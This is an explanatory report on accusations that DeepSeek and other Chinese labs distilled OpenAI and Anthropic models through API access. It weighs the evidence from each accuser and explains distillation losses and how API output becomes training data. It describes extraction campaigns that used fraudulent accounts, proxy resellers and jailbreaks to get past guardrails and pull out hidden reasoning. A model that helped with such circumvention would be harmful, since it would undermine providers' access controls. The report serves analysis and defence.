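# The DeepSeek distillation allegations and how much AI capability leaks through model APIs

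## DeepSeek's models, paid API access and distillation

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng founded it in July 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded eight years earlier. The company builds large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and publishes most of them for anyone to download. Two of its models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, came close to the best American models at what looked like a small fraction of the cost. By the end of that January, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had trained its models on output from OpenAI's, as Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*.

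### V3, R1 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and reported that it has 671 billion parameters (DeepSeek, 2024). Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which saves a great deal of computing. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that models read and write and that providers bill by. In the company's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

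R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model: it writes out a long step-by-step text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Very few such models existed at the time. The best known was OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024 and fully released that December. DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning (DeepSeek, 2025). It put R1's weights online under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

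The stock market reacted a week later, on Monday 27 January. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies train on, fell 17% and lost close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The Nasdaq index dropped more than 3%. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, listed the apparent reasons at the time: R1 matched o1 on several benchmarks, DeepSeek's free app had passed ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store, and the company said it had built its model in two months for under $6 million. If a leading model cost so little, investors had to wonder whether demand for chips would be high enough to justify Nvidia's share price.

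People have drawn conclusions from the $6 million figure that it doesn't support. It comes from a table in DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies the hours that V3's training took on Nvidia H800 GPUs by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
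| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure is the hypothetical cost of renting the chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek's researchers stated that it excludes their earlier research and their trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase price of the 2,048 chips in the cluster. The figure is for V3, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI finds DeepSeek used its data to train R1 reasoning model* (2025) attributed it to R1, a common mistake. McKenna's comparison with the reported cost of o1 has a similar flaw, since o1's counterpart is R1 and the table does not list R1's training.

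The table has no line for buying data either. Its figures would be the same whether DeepSeek gathered all its training text from the open web or paid a rival for some of it, so the low total is poor evidence for or against distillation.

### What an API customer gets

Most American AI companies do not publish the weights of their best models. They sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send requests to a model on the provider's computers and receive answers without receiving the model itself. A request and its answer make up one exchange. Access is usually metered, meaning the provider counts the tokens and charges for them. The same counting lets the provider cap a customer's use and keep logs.

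At launch, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. A 1,000-token question with a 2,000-token answer therefore cost about half a cent.

An API customer receives text, while the model's weights, training data and training methods stay with the provider. Helen Toner, who runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, explained why this difference matters in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). The weights of a leading model probably fill a file of several terabytes, and a thief who copied it would have the model's full abilities without needing the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. Toner notes that a valuable training secret may fit in a single sentence, but an API does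 not give customers the training methods either. Providers sometimes also withhold part of the text a model generates, as OpenAI did with o1's raw reasoning trace.

Some users buy access to a model through a reseller rather than directly from the provider, and some resellers hide who the real user is.

### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. V3's pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took about 96% of the GPU hours in the table above. The result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language, facts and code but only continues text. If it is given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

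Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to respond to requests. Developers collect example requests with good answers, written by people or by another model, and train the model to imitate those answers. The training uses the same next-token method but far less text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) stresses that when a model copies human reasoning, the examples it copies limit how well it can perform.

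Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need example answers to copy. The model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader can be a simple program that compares the final result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against tests. No such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers use a second model as the grader, and the first may learn to score well without getting better at the task. DeepSeek credits RL with most of R1's reasoning ability. SFT and RL together make up the "post-training" that accounts for only $10,000 of V3's bill.

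### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google. The most accurate systems were often large, sometimes combining the predictions of ten networks, and too expensive to run for millions of users. The researchers wanted a small model that behaved like the big one. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown that such compression was possible, and Hinton and colleagues generalised the technique.

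Their idea was that a teacher's wrong answers are informative. An image classifier shown a BMW gives nearly all its probability to the right label. It also gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck", and a far tinier one to "carrot". That ordering holds knowledge about what resembles what, and a plain label ("BMW") throws it away. The trouble is that numbers so close to zero hardly affect training. So the researchers softened them. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with

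$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher $T$ flattens the distribution and makes the small probabilities large enough to learn from. The student trains to match the teacher's softened probabilities at that same high temperature and goes back to $T = 1$ for use.

The method worked well on a standard test, recognising handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened outputs, its errors fell to 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one number in that network, which represented how often 3s occur, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The large network's outputs for 2s and 8s had evidently carried some information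 about 3s.

These results on digits do not show how much a language model gains from a rival's text. The 2015 method also relies on the teacher's probability for every class, whereas an API's basic output is finished text. Toner explains that distillation now often means a simpler process, in which developers prompt a model and train a different model on its outputs. Much of this is SFT, as defined above, with another model's answers as the examples.

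Companies routinely distill their own models. Google distills its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and developers use the technique to fit models onto phones. Academics distill commercial models for research, which the industry largely accepts as long as they aren't building a competing product. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six smaller models, which it released. It had already used an R1-series model as a teacher in V3's post-training, although R1 itself starts from V3's base model. When it released R1, DeepSeek changed its licence to let outsiders train on its API's outputs.

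Unauthorized distillation is distillation that breaks the provider's terms or access rules, though the training procedure can be identical to Google's. US agencies and companies call it adversarial distillation or a distillation attack, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) defines it to include the unauthorized use of a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

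Capability leakage is the lasting gain in a rival's own models that comes from access to a provider's outputs. It differs from the help a user gets by using the provider's model. If an engineer in Hangzhou asks ChatGPT to repair some code, that help stops when OpenAI closes the account. But if the engineer's company trains a model on ChatGPT's answers, the company keeps any capability the model gains.

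### OpenAI's rules in 2024

In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers noticed the activity at the centre of the dispute, according to a Bloomberg report that SiliconANGLE relayed. Two OpenAI rules are relevant to that period.

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), dated 14 November 2023, governed the API and forbade customers to use output "to develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services". Customers could still use output to build in-house tools that sort or classify data, and to fine-tune OpenAI's models within OpenAI's own service. The terms also barred "model extraction or stealing attacks", reselling access to an account, and trading in API keys, the passwords that identify a paying customer. Customers owned the output, but training a rival chatbot on it would still breach the contract. ChatGPT's consumer terms contained the same ban on developing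 competing models, and the version in force from 11 December 2024, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024), also prohibited the automated extraction of output.

The other rule restricted access by location. China was never on OpenAI's list of supported countries, but many developers there reached the API through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) describes memos that OpenAI sent them in June 2024, saying it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported regions. The block took effect on 9 July.

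OpenAI's block on access from China left a legitimate route open through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which sells OpenAI's models. *Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models* reports that Microsoft told PYMNTS eligible customers in China could keep using the models on servers outside the country. Some months later, Microsoft closed this route to individuals but kept it for businesses, according to Feng in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*. A Chinese company using an OpenAI model in late 2024 was therefore not necessarily breaking any access rule. However, the ban on competing models in OpenAI's own terms applied to API customers wherever they were.

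### Four claims to keep apart

Discussion of the DeepSeek affair tends to slide between four statements:

1. People linked to DeepSeek collected large amounts of output from OpenAI's models.
2. DeepSeek used that output to train V3, R1 or both.
3. The training on that output caused a given part of those models' ability.
4. A rival state that bought metered access under licence would gain as much for its own models as unlicensed collectors do.

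A provider's logs record which accounts requested what, so they can support the claim that text was collected, but they don't show what happened to it afterwards. The best evidence of whether DeepSeek trained on the text would be its internal records, and Nolan pointed out in January 2025 that without them OpenAI would struggle to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done.

Measuring how much the model gained from any OpenAI output in its training data would require comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained without that output. Even a complete list of the training data would not be enough, because a few billion tokens from OpenAI among 14.8 trillion might have mattered a lot or hardly at all.

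Leakage under licensed access is a separate question. The seller would know the customer, set the price, cap the volume and read the logs, which should reduce the leakage. But a licensed customer could openly send the kind of traffic that gets a disguised account closed.

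## What OpenAI, Microsoft and later accusers reported

### January 2025

Nolan recounted that rumours that DeepSeek had distilled an American model started with V3 in December 2024 and grew when R1 came out. The first specific accusation came from inside Microsoft. Bloomberg reported in late January that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts, which give access to the API, the previous autumn. Microsoft believed the accounts were affiliated with DeepSeek, according to a summary by Data Center Dynamics, a trade news site.

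The summary uses the word "exfiltrated", which security people normally use for files stolen from inside a network, but nobody has reported a break-in here. The accounts would have received ordinary API answers, so the suspicion must have been based on how much text they requested and who was behind them. Microsoft did not publish the number of exchanges, name the OpenAI model involved or explain what tied the accounts to DeepSeek.

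OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had "some evidence" linking DeepSeek to distillation. It also said that it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had revoked the accounts responsible. But in its statement to reporters, OpenAI said only that Chinese companies "and others" constantly try to distill American models, without naming DeepSeek, and it declined to give Nolan details of its evidence.

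David Sacks, whom President Trump had just put in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy, made the strongest claim. He told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but he did not describe the evidence. OpenAI, which held the logs, claimed only "some evidence", so it's hard to give Sacks's stronger wording much weight.

People have since described these statements as firmer than they were. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) said that both OpenAI and Microsoft had claimed in January 2025 that R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT. Microsoft had made no such claim in public, and OpenAI's was more tentative.

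### The House committee's report

On 16 April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China, a bipartisan body chaired by the Republican John Moolenaar, released an investigation of DeepSeek. Much of it covered other matters, such as user data flowing to China, censored answers and restricted Nvidia chips. The committee had met American industry leaders, and it concluded that DeepSeek was "highly likely" to have used distillation to copy leading US models.

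The same day, a press release from the chairman's side, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), presented it as fact that DeepSeek had trained on unlawfully obtained material. The minority's release, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), kept the word "likely".

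The committee described how the collection supposedly worked. DeepSeek staff used aliases and bought dozens of accounts, paying through a web of international banking channels so that nobody could tell who they were. Industry leaders told the committee that they had "high confidence" in this. OpenAI supplied the most detailed evidence, in a written submission that made several points:

- DeepSeek employees had got around guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning.
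- R1's reasoning had structures and turns of phrase that matched the behaviour of OpenAI's models.
- DeepSeek employees had used OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data.
- DeepSeek had probably also used leading open models to generate training data.

The grading and filtering matter most for judging whether DeepSeek used the output for training, because a company has little reason to have a rival's model clean its training data unless it intends to train on the result. OpenAI's account went well beyond what anyone had said in January, although OpenAI did not specify which DeepSeek model the data was for.

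The resemblance in style is the only item on the list that an outsider could examine, because anyone can download R1 and read its reasoning. But OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning traces from customers, so only OpenAI could compare the full traces of both models.

OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek was the first company to deploy a model replicating its o-series, the line that began with o1. DeepSeek could have been first through copying or through good research. The committee published no logs, account names or dates, and its information came from companies that compete with DeepSeek. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) noted that DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

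### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

OpenAI returned to the subject on 12 February 2026 with a memo to the same committee. According to Bloomberg's account, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, OpenAI believed that over the intervening year, accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, which mask the source of the requests they pass along. It also believed that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect output from American models automatically. OpenAI also pointed to networks of unauthorized resellers and described the new methods as "obfuscated" and designed to evade its defences.

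By OpenAI's account, a year of closing accounts had not stopped the activity but had pushed the people behind it towards intermediaries, which makes them harder to identify. OpenAI's language is tentative in places for this reason. In Bloomberg's paraphrase, the internal review behind the finding about routers "suggests" what the accounts were doing.

The memo was mostly about models that DeepSeek had not yet released. OpenAI accused the company of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs to train R1's successors. Evidence of collection in 2025 is some reason to suspect the same people of collection in 2024, but it can't show what went into V3 or R1. In response, Moolenaar treated the new and old allegations as one, predicting that Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models just as they had when they "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

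FDD describes the memo as a public release. Neither FDD nor Bloomberg reported any count of accounts or exchanges from it. OpenAI declined to comment further, and DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond.

### Anthropic's counts

Eleven days later, Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China, published the first numbers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it said it had identified campaigns by three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and attributed to them over 16 million exchanges sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek was listed first but accounted for by far the least traffic, with over 150,000 exchanges, or about 1% of the total. MiniMax had over 13 million.

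According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's requests had three main purposes. Some drew out Claude's reasoning on a wide range of tasks, for instance by asking it to write out the thinking behind an existing answer. Others had Claude score answers against a rubric, which made it a grader for reinforcement learning. A third group asked for harmless ways to answer politically sensitive questions about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thought these were probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer away from such topics.

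Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in attributing each campaign to a particular company. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts sent similar requests in coordinated bursts and shared payment methods. Anthropic traced the accounts to specific researchers at the company.

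This evidence is stronger than anyone had offered before. A provider can count the exchanges on its own servers exactly, so the uncertainty is about who sent them, and several independent clues pointing to the same people are hard to dismiss. But Anthropic only described the kinds of clues it had, without publishing them. It also named no DeepSeek model that had trained on the results and gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign, so the 150,000 exchanges could have come before R1 or long after it.

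The evidence against MiniMax is stronger. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also checked the timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. This doesn't prove what MiniMax did with the text, but it's hard to think of an ordinary customer who behaves that way. Anthropic reported nothing comparable about V3 or R1.

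Anthropic next accused Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and technology group that makes the Qwen models, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. In a June 2026 letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, it called the campaign the largest known attack of this kind on Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic alleged in the letter that the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

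By September the figures were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese labs and gives minimum counts for five. The daily averages below are each count divided by the number of days in its period.

| Company | Count published in February 2026 | Count published in September 2026 | Period of the September count | Average per day in that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
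| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | none | none | none |
| SenseTime | none | none | none | none |

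The totals cover such different periods that they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's count is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers two weeks rather than three months. It is also unclear how Alibaba's count rose from 28.8 million to 151 million within about three months. Traffic may have surged after the June letter, or Anthropic may have later attributed more of it to Alibaba.

Anthropic found that DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges included requests from DeepSeek's own customers, which DeepSeek had passed to Claude and answered with Claude's responses. The customers, who were using coding tools connected to DeepSeek, thought they were getting a DeepSeek model. One of them, an IT operator handling data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry, sent requests that exposed working passwords for a government database. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek kept exchanges from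 this traffic for training and found a way to recover reasoning that Claude would normally have shown only in summary.

Capability could leak only through the exchanges that DeepSeek trained on. Anthropic did not say how many of the 12.1 million those were, so the figure can't be read as a count of training examples.

The September cases also show why attribution is hard. Many Chinese labs reach Claude through the same proxy services, which resell access through thousands of false accounts. Some accounts in a pool that Anthropic tied to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it could get Claude's output without sending the requests itself. A count of exchanges from a company's known accounts will miss text it bought.

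In the same report, Anthropic published web domains and a network address for a dating-app scam so that others could look for them, but it published no such identifiers for the distillation cases. It did say more than it had in February about how Claude's outputs were used, at least by Alibaba. Anthropic wrote that Alibaba had turned Claude's reasoning into examples for supervised fine-tuning and trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on them. For DeepSeek, it again named no model.

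Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells the product in question and has long supported US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In February it argued that the rapid progress of the Chinese labs depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that distillation therefore strengthened the case for the restrictions. The counts alone don't support that claim. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, pointed out that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one campaign improved a model, and that the gain probably varies with the skill targeted and the lab's ability to use the data.

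### The US government's accusations

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The actors hid behind proxy accounts and used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that a State Department cable then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February.

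A week before Kratsios's memo, the House Select Committee on China had published a second investigation, covering chip smuggling and distillation (*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). By then some people in Washington took the original accusation as settled. Yusuf Mahmood, who writes for the America First Policy Institute, told the committee in written testimony that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model, but external data is a far broader category than OpenAI's output.

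The most direct official accusation came on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI jointly issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024.

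The agencies made a claim about DeepSeek that OpenAI had only hinted at in January 2025. They wrote that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data, and that it had used the data to train V3 and R1. They stated this without hedging, but said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of what the companies were doing.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. The figure does omit data, but the agencies didn't estimate the cost of what DeepSeek distilled, so it's unclear whether including it would change the total much.

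The agencies listed twelve models that they said DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most of the twelve came out after R1, and the list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the model that R1 was built to match. A second list gives the skills that DeepSeek targeted, including legal work, creative writing, question answering and agentic functions (multi-step tasks that a model carries out with software tools). It doesn't include mathematics, which R1 was known for, although the agencies did write more generally that DeepSeek had targeted reasoning.

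The section on DeepSeek doesn't count exchanges or accounts, or explain how the agencies know what DeepSeek trained on. They may have secret intelligence that they could hardly publish, and they may also have relied partly on the companies. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, and OpenAI had been briefing Congress since at least the spring of 2025. The House committee drew on OpenAI and other American companies, and the agencies may well have used some of the same evidence, so the number of accusers is a bad guide to the number of independent observations.

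The agencies made the strongest claim about how much the companies gained from distillation. They called it the "core" of the six companies' development strategy and wrote that it significantly shortened development times and cut costs. They based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak support because scale reflects how much a company wanted the data more than how much the data helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* noted in October that neither the agencies nor Anthropic had quantified distillation's role in China's AI sector.

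### The replies from DeepSeek and Beijing

DeepSeek has mostly not responded to the accusations. It was silent about the House report and OpenAI's memo, and neither it nor the other two firms had publicly answered Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed, a technology news site, covered them. In September it did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The exception came in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper and DeepSeek's researchers denied having trained the model by copying OpenAI's reasoning.

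A company's failure to answer a reporter by deadline is not an admission, but DeepSeek has not released the training records that could confirm or refute the allegations.

The Chinese government has been more vocal. The day after the advisory, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress in AI to its own technological strength. The same day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

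Much of the Commerce Ministry's answer, however, defended distillation rather than denying it. The spokesperson called it a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, including American ones, and accused Washington of smearing a common practice as aggression. American companies had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models, the spokesperson added, without naming them. A government can consistently hold both that distillation is harmless and that this accusation is false, so the defence is not a confession, though there would be less need to argue that the practice is normal if Chinese companies hadn't done it. Neither ministry addressed the specifics, such as whether DeepSeek staff had controlled the accounts that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic described.

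Chinese state media had made a similar argument about Alibaba in June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of distillers three months later. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper's request for comment.

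### Which claims the accusers support

In the table, "asserted" means that the accuser published no evidence that would let others confirm its claim about DeepSeek. All the accusers described access that broke a provider's rules, so none offers evidence about what a licensed customer would gain.

| Accuser | DeepSeek collected outputs | It trained on them | They caused a given gain | Licensed access would leak as much | Can outsiders check? |
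|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's researchers, via Bloomberg, January 2025 | Asserted | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, January 2025 | Asserted | "Some evidence" | No | No | No |
| Sacks, January 2025 | Asserted | Asserted | No | No | No |
| House Select Committee on China, April 2025 | Asserted, with "dozens" of accounts | "Highly likely" | No | No | Only R1's style |
| OpenAI's memo, February 2026 | Asserted | Asserted, mainly for R1's successors | No | No | No |
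| Anthropic, February 2026 | Over 150,000 exchanges | Asserted, no model named | Asserted for Chinese labs generally, not measured | No | No |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days | Asserted, no model named | Asserted for distillation generally, not measured | No | No |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Asserted, no count for DeepSeek | Asserted for V3 and R1 | Asserted, not measured | No | Only the list of models, against release dates |

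## How API answers are turned into training data

The exchanges that Anthropic counted are only raw material. A developer still has to choose the questions, throw out bad answers and decide which stage of training to use the rest in. How much the student model can learn also depends on what the API returns, which is much less than the 2015 distillation method needs.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

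In the 2015 method, the student sees the probability that the teacher gave to every possible output. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, brought the method to machine translation, where the output is a string of tokens. A modern language model picks each token from a vocabulary that often has more than 100,000 entries, so the student has that many probabilities to match at every position in the text. Training tries to minimise a number called the loss, which here is

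$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = -T^2 \sum_{j=1}^{L} \sum_{k \in V} q^{(T)}(k \mid x, y_{<j}) \, \log p^{(T)}(k \mid x, y_{<j})$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<j}$ is the text before position $j$, $L$ is the length of the text and $V$ is the vocabulary. The teacher gives token $k$ the probability $q$ and the student gives it $p$, both softened at temperature $T$. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match at every position. A high temperature shrinks the training updates to the student's weights by a factor of about $T^2$, so Hinton and colleagues multiplied by $T^2$ to compensate. For translation, Kim and Rush found that $T = 1$, which means no softening, worked best.

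An API customer usually can't compute this loss. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a training method for people in that position, lists what they lack: the teacher's raw scores for each token, its gradients (the adjustments that training would make to its weights) and its internal representations. What they do have is the text $\hat{y}$ that the teacher wrote, and they can train the student to reproduce it:

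$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of SFT. Each token in the teacher's answer adds a penalty, which is larger the lower the probability the student assigned to that token. The sum excludes the prompt's tokens because the student is trained only to produce the answer.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and only three continuations are possible. The probabilities below are invented.

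| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | SFT loss if the API returns this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Sydney | 8% | 40% | 0.92 |
| Melbourne | 2% | 10% | 2.30 |

If the teacher's probabilities are known, the loss at $T = 1$ is the average of the last column weighted by the teacher's column, or 0.74. An API customer gets only one token, most likely "Canberra", which gives a loss of 0.69. Over many samples, the customer's average loss would also be 0.74. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, likewise describes sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution.

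Both methods therefore aim at the same target, but a sample reveals much less of it. From the answer "Canberra", the student can't learn that the teacher gives Sydney a higher probability than Melbourne, and the customer would need about 50 samples on average to see "Melbourne" once. Long answers make this worse because two samples soon diverge, so the customer hardly ever sees the teacher continue the same text twice.

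The missing probabilities may matter less in practice than this suggests. When Kim and Rush trained a student model on one translation per sentence, that translation accounted for only about 1.3% of the teacher's probability on the German–English pair. The student still did better on English to German than one trained to match the teacher's probabilities word by word, and about equally well on Thai to English. Text is also easier to use because, as Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 7* of an online course on post-training, matching probabilities token by token only works if both models divide text into the same tokens, which is unusual for models from different companies.

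API customers probably lose more by not seeing how the teacher would judge the student's own writing. A student that copies learns from text the teacher wrote. When it later writes on its own, it has to continue from its own mistakes, and it has seen no examples of recovering from mistakes the teacher never makes. Lambert borrows a result from research on imitation learning. If the student errs at each step with a small probability $\epsilon$, its total error over $L$ steps can grow as $\epsilon L^2$, since one early mistake can spoil everything after it. If the student practises on its own attempts and the teacher corrects them, the worst case falls to $\epsilon L$. Lambert calls this more of an analogy for language models, but if it holds, doubling the length of a reasoning trace could quadruple the total error of a student that only copies.

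Thinking Machines describes a remedy in which the student model generates an answer and the teacher model assigns a probability to each token in it. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a company has for its own models and any open model it downloads.

### Four uses of a teacher's output

Developers use a teacher model's text for more than copying its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how they can use a rival's output in each stage of training. The table below groups these uses slightly differently from CNAS.

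| Use | What the developer sends | What comes back | Stage it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Questions and requests | Finished answers | SFT |
| Reasoning traces | Hard problems, preferably with known results | Worked steps and a final answer | SFT, sometimes pretraining |
| Tasks and cleaned data | Seed examples, documents or raw training text | New problems, labels or tidier text | All stages |
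| Grading | A task, criteria and the student's attempts | Scores or rankings | RL |

The accusations against DeepSeek touch on all four.

### Example answers

In the simplest use, the developer gathers requests of the kind the student should handle, sends them to the API and saves the answers. The developer then removes refusals, duplicates and incomplete answers, and trains the student on the rest with the SFT loss above. Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, by Lambert's count, a tiny fraction of the size of a pretraining corpus.

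The SFT loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so if the teacher gets a date wrong, training makes the student more likely to give that wrong date. Thinking Machines, citing earlier research, also warns that a student can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. That is plausible, because good medical answers have much the same structure across thousands of examples, while a particular fact about a drug may appear only once.

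Student models also copy their teacher's verbal habits. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks this is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude.

### Reasoning traces

The answer to a competition maths problem may be a single number, which gives a student model almost nothing to imitate. A reasoning trace shows how the teacher set up the problem, tried an approach and checked the result, and every token adds a term to the loss. Reasoning traces have made datasets larger. OpenThoughts3, a public reasoning dataset from 2025, has 1.2 million examples and roughly 10 billion tokens, which is over 8,000 tokens per example, compared with about 190 in Alpaca.

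The developer sends a hard problem and gets back a final answer and, if the provider shows it, the model's reasoning trace. The developer uses most of the resulting examples for supervised fine-tuning. Lambert says this kind of data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning trace.

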